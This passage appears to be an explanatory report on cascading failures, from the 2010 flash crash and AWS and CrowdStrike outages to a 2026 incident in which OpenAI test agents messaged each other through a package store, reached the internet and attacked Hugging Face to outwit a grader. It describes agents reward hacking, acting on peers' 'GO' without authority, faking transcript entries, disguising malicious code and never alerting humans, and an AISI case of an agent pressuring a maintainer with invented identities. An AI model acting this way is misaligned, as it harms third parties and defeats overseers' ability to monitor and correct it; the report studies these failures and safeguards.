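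In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-mini lost more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. When trading resumed, buyers had returned and the price began to climb.

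By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed most of the buyers. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a cent, which dealers post without expecting anyone to accept them. By 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

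None of these programs had to malfunction for the crash to happen. High-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, so testing their programs on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. The trigger is less certain than how the crash grew. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel. US prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash, though the 2010 findings don't mention him.

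### How well later circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far. The SEC approved pauses for individual shares in June 2010, and price bands began to replace them in 2013. The bands block trades too far from a share's recent average price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, does so again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%.

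Trading pauses have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. The pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth, and the prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held. The market-wide rule worked better in March 2020, when it stopped trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the rule had worked as intended, and found little sign that investors had rushed to sell before the limit was reached. But the market still closed 12% down on one of those days. A pause can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but it can't do much about a fall caused by bad news.

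A similar rule in China had worse results in January 2016. It paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The two limits were so close together that investors had reason to sell before the second one stopped trading. On 7 January the market was open for less than half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

The benefit of circuit breakers is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the same trading days without them. The five-second pause in E-mini trading in 2010 remains the most striking case, partly because every E-mini trade passed through one exchange that could halt trading. AI agents that affect each other through websites and shared code have no central exchange that could pause their interactions.

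### Amazon, October 2025

Redundancy caused the next failure, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Many AWS services depend on a database called DynamoDB, which other systems find through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program keeps writing new plans for where the database's name should point, and three copies of a second program apply them, so that the system can survive the loss of one copy.

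On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked before starting that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan because it was many versions out of date. This left the address pointing to nothing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and none of the copies could repair it.

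The failure then passed through a series of services in northern Virginia:

| What failed | Why | How engineers ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database | Its address was empty | Restored the address by hand by 2:25 a.m. |
| The system that starts new servers | Too many physical machines had to re-register at once | Limited incoming work and restarted the managing computers from 4:14 a.m. |
| Network connections for new servers | A backlog of settings had built up | Reduced the load, with normal service by 10:36 a.m. |
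| Load balancers, which divide traffic among servers | Health checks failed on servers whose connections were not ready | Switched off automatic removal of capacity at 9:36 a.m. |

Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. Most of the delay came from the recovery. Each physical machine holds a temporary registration, and many registrations had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the machines queued to renew them. The queue was so long that renewals timed out before they finished, which added more work to the queue. The simple branching model cannot represent this, because in that model a repaired system stops causing failures.

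The load balancers had a similar feedback loop. Their health checks alternated between pass and fail, so the system kept removing working servers and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which caused the system to remove even more capacity.

AWS's customer support site failed for a different reason. It was designed to bypass an account database if the database didn't respond. During the outage, the database instead returned invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. An AI agent that returns a confident wrong answer could also defeat this kind of safeguard.

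Afterwards, AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and to test the recovery process as well as normal operation.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The CrowdStrike failure was larger, but it was hardly a cascade. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent its customers a small file describing new kinds of attack. According to the company's root cause analysis, the file called for 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

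CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, hospitals and banks failed within hours of each other, but the failures did not spread from one organization to another. They all came from the same file, which makes this a common-cause failure.

CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. Earlier files had not exposed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the last field. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages. If it had first sent this file to 1% of the computers that crashed, and waited before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have gone down.

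The failure did cascade within some companies. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the changes. Other airlines recovered much sooner from the same faulty file. Among the companies hit by the shared flaw, the length of the disruption depended on each company's own systems.

### The outages of November 2026

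In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the US government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. The stated causes also differed, and included a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a faulty internal update at Apple.

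A Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November cut off email and other services for almost a full day. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reached 74 countries. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the servers that direct traffic to its email service had a hidden defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North America was at its busiest time of day.

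Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports a 14% cut in capacity, which would have given each remaining server about 16% more work even before any Teams traffic arrived. As servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere, and more than 80% of the affected servers failed. A shared defect had made all these servers fragile, and the redistribution passed the load from one to the next, as in a power grid.

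On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the US for nearly five hours. The agency's statement, in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), describes a flood of about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which disrupted radar and radio at 17 of 22 regional control centres. Investigators traced the excess traffic to two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

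The ground stop worked as a circuit breaker. It kept more aircraft from taking off while controllers had fewer working instruments, though it couldn't repair the network. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, but not all because of the stop. The FAA has switched off a broadcast function on about 60 similar routers, but the root cause was still under investigation when it issued the statement.

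Microsoft and the FAA both deny that AI played a part. The claim that it did has a weak source. Tangermann (2026) reports in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had heard it from "one guy in the tech industry".

*NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) describes three days of trouble on the classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency. The outage was indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted properly after this patching.

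It is unclear how much of this to attribute to AI. Matishak reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) that nobody had established whether AI or people found the flaw behind the NSA's maintenance. If AI found it, it worked correctly. The damage came from how quickly people then had to change old systems, and leaving the flaw open might have been worse.

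### Failures that begin with an AI agent or model

Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, first-hand accounts of AI agents that damaged other systems mostly describe short chains of failure. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit programming agent had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced a separation between test and live databases. The failure spread only from the agent to the database, and restoring a saved copy ended it.

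AI companies' automated systems can also use up a shared resource. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that the bandwidth used for its images and videos had risen by 50% in little over a year, partly because of crawlers, programs that were collecting data largely to train AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a long video on the site, and some of its connections filled up for about an hour. The crawlers had already used up some of the spare capacity that would have absorbed this rush.

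An outage at one AI provider can disrupt many firms at once. According to OpenAI's account of its outage on 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the servers that control its computing clusters. Stored copies of internal addresses hid the problem at first, so the installation continued. Engineers then struggled to remove the software because they needed the overloaded servers to do it. ChatGPT and the API that other companies use to access OpenAI's models were badly disrupted for over four hours. Any product that relied on those models and had no alternative would have stopped working too, but OpenAI's account covers only its own systems.

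A supplier can also withdraw a model on purpose. In June 2025, Varun Mohan, chief executive of the programming tool Windsurf, said that Anthropic had cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf looked for capacity elsewhere and warned its users of shortages. Anthropic acted after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, so rivalry was the trigger, but Windsurf's dependence on one supplier's models would have been a weakness even without that rivalry.

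Switching automatically to another model when the first one fails is an obvious precaution, but it can spread the failure if every firm does it. Suppose one provider handles half of all calls and two others handle a quarter each. If the largest fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each suddenly gets twice its normal traffic. Microsoft's servers failed in much the same way under far less extra load.

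### What the public record leaves out

Most of these systems followed fixed rules, so they are a better guide to some AI failures than to others. An AI agent can exhaust a quota or flood a queue, as an ordinary program can. It can also work around an obstacle or persuade another agent to help, which no program in the Amazon outage could do. These abilities might make a cascade easier to stop, or much harder.

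Companies also choose what to publish. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has a broad and significant impact on customers, so the public record consists largely of cascades that nobody stopped in time. The companies responsible also write these accounts, and they have an interest in how customers and courts see the cause.

The branching model illustrates how misleading such a record could be. With the earlier example's branching ratio of 0.8, the average fault causes five failures. If companies published only the cascades with ten or more failures, the public would hear of about one fault in eight, and the published cascades would average 22 failures. Anyone who took those cascades as typical would estimate a branching ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.8.

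## The 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that it meant to keep apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, although nobody had told them to. In less than a week the agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also had records of their reasoning, so this is the best-documented case of misbehaviour spreading among AI agents.

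On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for which they studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. Wijk and Cotra are at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

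### From a stray note to an attack

OpenAI gave its agents a shared store of software packages so that they could install programs without going on the internet. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began to find such notes the next day and wrote their own, and the store gradually became a message board. By late May, agents had reached the internet, partly with the help of messages they read in the store.

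OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic put the store out of service. The security team discovered that somebody had taken control of the store. They rebuilt it, which erased the messages. But the leaders who handled the outage did not realize that agents had been communicating, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

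One of those tests, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

| Date in July | Event |
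| --- | --- |
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 9 | Agents break into a test application that a customer runs on Modal, a cloud service, and later use it as a base |
| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' access keys exposed online and posts them on the board |
| 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more drop other projects to join |
| 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stop running; others gain wider control of Hugging Face's systems |
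| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that have broken into its own research network |
| 20–21 | OpenAI connects the two events and makes its involvement public |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It's unclear how much more the agents would have done if so many had not stopped on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down but could not identify it, so nobody can credit a safeguard with stopping them.

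### An attack that could not have raised a score

The agents already had the answers to their test, because within hours of starting the new board they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Cotra admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to having assumed that they wanted to steal those answers.

But some of the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the grader would also read their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. For many of the tasks, the intended weakness could not produce the flag. So the agents set out to deceive the grader, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the grader worked.

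OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. An agent that simply submitted the calculated flag would have passed.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter article published the same day, names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident.

The first is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which taught the model to do similar things. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

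The internal model's persistence made this worse. OpenAI had trained it to keep working for a long time, and it rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

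The third cause OpenAI identifies is unauthorised communication between agents. The company trains its models to work in teams through an official tool, and believes this behaviour carried over to agents that had no such tool and were not supposed to work together. The rate of unauthorised contact stayed roughly level during training, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Finally, agents adopted goals from one another. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, though the second agent had no more right to give permission than the first did.

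The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Outsiders have read messages and reasoning that show the agents adopting each other's goals. Only OpenAI has given an account of what happened in training, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover it.

OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning during these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

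### Accepted errors, exhausted resources and a shared flaw

The failures spread by all four routes from the camping shop example. The false belief about the grader spread because agents accepted a wrong output as input. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and told it that the grader was strict about method. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents to defeat a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer, either directly or through other agents.

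The agents were better at correcting errors they could test. When one of them wrongly predicted when their virtual computers would next reset, others quickly noticed. Their most important mistake was believing that a plain flag would not be enough. It was the hardest to catch because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not report that a plain flag had been enough.

In the outage of 4 July, agents exhausted a shared resource. The store failed under their combined traffic, which could have happened without any agent intending it. During the attack itself, some agents clogged a queue that others were trying to use and ignored requests to pause.

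The shared flaw is clearest in what happened after OpenAI erased the first board. On 8 July, agents that could no longer read any of the old messages started two new boards about five hours apart, and the founder of the second new board did not know about the first new one. Erasing the messages had not removed the tendency to write them. The internal model had trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned the tendency then. Other inventions also appeared more than once. For example, two agents separately thought of giving themselves a personal mailbox before any agent clearly copied the idea.

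The incident supports Anderson's argument that copies of one model are likely to misbehave together. OpenAI gave thousands of copies the same impossible task at once, with a shared store available, and that combination triggered the misbehavior.

The agents' silence fits the same argument. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance of no report at all would have been about six in a million. A large group of similar agents therefore did not protect OpenAI by making a report likely. Some agents reasoned that they had nobody to tell. A reporting channel could fix that, but none of them looked for one.

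The failure also spread from one model to another. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of OpenAI's package store. By then, many of the agents that had started the incident were no longer running.

### Whether the board changed the agents or attracted cheats

Copied behaviour is the remaining route and the hardest to establish. Agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, so they were misbehaving, or close to it, before any peer could influence them. As early as 13 May, a single agent had used somebody else's exposed access key to search Hugging Face for a missing file. An agent might therefore try a small version of the attack alone.

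The board changed what agents did next. When one agent first got data out of a Hugging Face server, early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the effort. The share rose to more than 90% within hours. The agents had the same model and tasks as before, but they now also had a message from a peer.

The message may only have spread word of an opportunity that any of the agents would have taken if it had found it alone. Or seeing others attack may have made agents willing to do something they would otherwise have refused to do.

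Most of the evidence on motives supports the first reading. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader, and only 21 in helping their peers or the group. (An agent could have several motives.) Fewer cases support the second reading, but some are hard to explain any other way, such as the agent that had paused until it read "GO". Another agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task and continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

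Agents also persuaded each other to give up their own chances of completing their tasks. The group was trying to learn how the grader worked, and some experiments required an agent to risk failing its task. One agent that still had a very large budget objected that it would forfeit its chance, but agreed after others told it to make the sacrifice. A lone agent would have had no reason to do this. However, many volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

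Agents also sometimes restrained each other. One that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first complied, although agents on the same board were planning far worse. A few agents read the board, judged the attack unethical and declined to take part.

It seems most plausible that impossible tasks led cheating agents to the board, and that the board then turned their scattered cheating into one large attack. It is unclear how much of the board's effect came from persuasion and how much from shared information, because the transcripts cover only agents that used it. Separating the two would require a comparison with agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board. Laboratory studies of copied behaviour make this kind of comparison on a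 much smaller scale.

The incident can't supply a branching ratio (the average number of agents each attacker recruited) either. If every attacker except the first had exactly one recruiter, the 700 attackers made 699 recruits, an average of just under one. The same calculation gives just under one for any cascade that has ended, however fast it grew. The average also hides how uneven the recruiting was. A post on a shared board can reach hundreds of agents, but most recruit none. OpenAI also launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from outside the group.

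### A failure without a rival

By the test used earlier, this incident is an example of an internal risk. OpenAI owned all the agents and had no conflict with Hugging Face. Even if all AI companies had shared one goal and trusted each other completely, the agents would still have had impossible tasks, a shared store and a habit of helping each other. Nothing in either report suggests that they would have behaved differently.

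The danger came from how well the agents cooperated, not from conflict between them, although they sometimes got in each other's way. Wijk and colleagues saw no agents free-riding on the others' work. Testing any one agent alone would have revealed the familiar problem of a model that cheats when it is stuck, but not the organised attack.

Competition could still have contributed indirectly, since it may be one reason why a company wants very persistent models or is reluctant to interrupt its tests. The two reports do not establish this, and it would not change what had to be fixed in July. OpenAI could have switched on the safeguards it later found effective without help from anyone else.

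The case is weaker evidence of systemic risk. The agents reached parts of two companies, a customer's application on Modal, and an account on another service. They did not compromise Modal's own platform or most of Hugging Face's. But many developers use Hugging Face, and the agents changed one of its private code repositories and proposed a change for its staff to adopt. Nobody merged the proposed change. If someone had, it might have reached systems whose owners had nothing to do with OpenAI.

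### The Mythos 5 case

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in its own tests, mostly with another company's model.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI warns that the actions were not separate incidents, since most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so these rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again.

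In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up. Later agents found and used these. AISI was running the agents separately, but a public website had linked them. The copying was on a far smaller scale than at OpenAI, but it happened without an internal store or a habit left over from OpenAI's training.

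The circumstances were otherwise similar. Both sets of agents had hard tasks and ran with safeguards switched off. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, so none of them escaped containment. AISI can't yet say when, or whether, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

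The combination looks less rare than OpenAI suggests, at least in cybersecurity tests, since there were two cases in one month. Anderson's worry also applies beyond copies of one model, because models from two companies responded to similar pressure in similar ways. Neither case shows how often agents do this in ordinary use, where safeguards are on and fewer tasks involve breaking into systems.

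### How far to trust the accounts

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The period excludes the origins of the behaviour in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

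A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to calling it independent because OpenAI could remove text, stop providing free computing or not invite the investigators again. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

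This criticism is more a reason to worry about what the report leaves out than to doubt what it contains. OpenAI had little to gain from letting outsiders publish that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company and that none had warned a human. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, also on LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint about OpenAI's own technical report, criticising it for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. OpenAI's shorter article quotes more than a dozen pieces of reasoning, though OpenAI chose which ones to include.

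A bigger problem is that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did so because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious code change as a harmless one, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved it.

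Anderson prefers monitors from a different model family for this reason. The investigators caught no outright lies by Sol, but they doubt they would have noticed any. The attackers had also faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones could have gone undetected.

The counts of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages come largely from simple text searches, but the figure of 700 attackers and the list of motives depend on Sol's classifications. The evidence on why agents joined is therefore the least reliable part of the account.

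The investigators also disagree with OpenAI about emphasis. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, judges it "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra worries that a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company and recruit each new model. The material that agents on another model reused on 19 July makes this easier to imagine. But the agents in this incident were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people, and there is no agreed scale for measuring how close an incident comes to AI takeover.

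### The response

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, locked away the internal model and paused part of the training of its newest models. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the old practice, the on-call staff who saw the alert of 27 June could let the test continue. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

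Stricter isolation removes links, and distrust of unauthorised instructions should reduce copying. Rewarding agents for stopping targets the shared flaw, and matters most if agents find another unplanned link. AISI is introducing live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and intends to have METR review its own incident.

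## What experts judge and official guidance recommends

OpenAI chose its new safeguards after seeing in detail how its agents had failed. Most organisations have no such detailed record of failures, so they rely on expert judgement about which failures to expect and official guidance on how to prevent them.

### A survey of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most worked at universities or other research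 organisations, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and then that both would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

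Cascading failures belong to a category called multi-agent risks, in which 109 of the experts claimed expertise. This category was not among the five most severe risks (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and false information) or the five that experts most often picked as a top concern. When the experts assumed cost-effective efforts, they gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only five risks more than 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their figure lies between 5% and 10%.

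The multi-agent category missed the top five, but only narrow differences separated the leading risks. The average severity of the first and fifth differed by just 0.05 on a five-point scale. Competitive dynamics, which is close to rivalry-driven risk, tied for first place. That doesn't show that experts consider rivalry more dangerous than internal failure, because they rated cascades only as part of the multi-agent category, which also includes conflict and collusion between agents.

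The ranking may also understate the importance of links between agents. One anonymous expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Saeri and colleagues selected comments partly for reflecting reasoning that several experts shared, though the panel never voted on this one. If the expert is right, much of the harm these links cause will appear under other headings. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, would fit under misalignment or dangerous capabilities as well as multi-agent risks.

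Other experts saw interaction among agents as a danger in itself. One feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault. Another worried more about many systems coordinating faster than people can intervene than about a single AI system suddenly becoming very powerful.

These percentages are expert judgments, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to check them against. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They also reject combining the percentages as if the risks were independent, because they never asked about the combined probability and the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. Combining them that way would give an 85% or higher chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, since the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least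 a 10% chance of causing one, assuming no new safeguards.

Repeated rounds can improve the experts' reasoning but can't supply missing data. One expert first rated education "minimally" vulnerable to multi-agent risks, then changed the rating to "highly" after reading other people's comments. The expert may have learned something real from the comments, or the group may have been converging on a shared mistake. Anonymity makes such convergence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

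The last round ended about eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it is hard to guess how the incident would have changed the ratings. Hundreds of agents joined a harmful project within hours, but OpenAI's later tests suggested that its ordinary safeguards could have made such behaviour much rarer.

### Scenarios for an electricity market

Experts can also work out how a failure might unfold without estimating how likely it is. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, surveys existing examples of systemic risk and then builds two scenarios, one about social welfare and one about a smart grid (an electricity network that software helps to run).

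The grid scenario contains four patterns: trading agents follow each other and make prices volatile; they keep energy prices high without any explicit agreement; agents of different kinds interact and produce chaotic price movements; and agents develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. The third pattern is a reason not to rely too much on variety among agents.

Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 framework for the Australian government, trace how herding could begin among households that use AI agents to choose an energy supplier:

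1. One supplier cuts its price slightly.
2. The households' agents all see the cut and switch to that supplier.
3. The supplier responds to the surge in demand by raising its price.
4. The agents all leave for the supplier that is now cheapest, which soon raises its price too.

Each agent has found its household the best available price, but together the agents keep prices swinging. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring a delay between an agent's decision and the switch, to give suppliers and regulators time to respond. If every agent waited exactly one day, however, they would all still switch together. Staggering the switching dates would spread out the demand, much as spreading trades over several days reduced extreme losses in Kohli's simulated stock market.

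A scenario like this can alert a designer to a feedback loop before anyone builds it, but it gives no reason to think the loop is likely or would grow large enough to cause a blackout.

### What official guidance covers

The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, discusses AI agents at much greater length than the first edition. According to Reid and colleagues' summary of the report, people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and interactions between agents add further risks.

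Reid and colleagues refer organisations to existing guidance on the safety of single agents, including a framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partner agencies. Their own framework, which appeared on 10 August 2026, covers agents that may fail together even if each is safe alone. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident followed about two weeks later.

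The framework is official only in a limited sense. The Gradient Institute wrote it for a government department, but its publication does not commit the government to anything. The safeguards are presented as options, and each organisation decides how to weigh their cost against the harm a failure could do.

This table matches seven kinds of safeguard to the four routes that failures take. The last column gives the best support for each, including evidence from earlier sections:

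| Safeguard | Main routes it addresses | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at handovers | Wrong output accepted as input | Tests |
| Limits on shared resources | Shared resource exhausted | Experience with other shared resources |
| Varied models | Shared flaw | Tests, which found small benefits |
| Isolation | Wrong output accepted; behaviour copied | Experience in computer security, and tests of some techniques |
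| Staged release | Shared flaw | Experience in the software industry |
| Incident reporting | All four | Opinion |
| Power to stop a group | All four, once a failure has begun | Experience in financial markets, with mixed results |

### When one owner governs all the agents

Reid and colleagues consider checks at handovers between AI systems to be among the most useful safeguards. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as ordinary text, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the empty fields would make the booking agent stop and ask for the missing details.

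Tests support checking the first step rather than relying on a critic at the end. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Copied behaviour is harder to test for. Reid and colleagues suggest prompts that make an agent dissent or reconsider its answer, but existing benchmarks measure how readily an agent adopts a wrong belief, not whether anyone can later correct that belief. The difficulty of correcting agents did more harm in the AI Village, where they kept searching for a contact list after people had told them it didn't exist.

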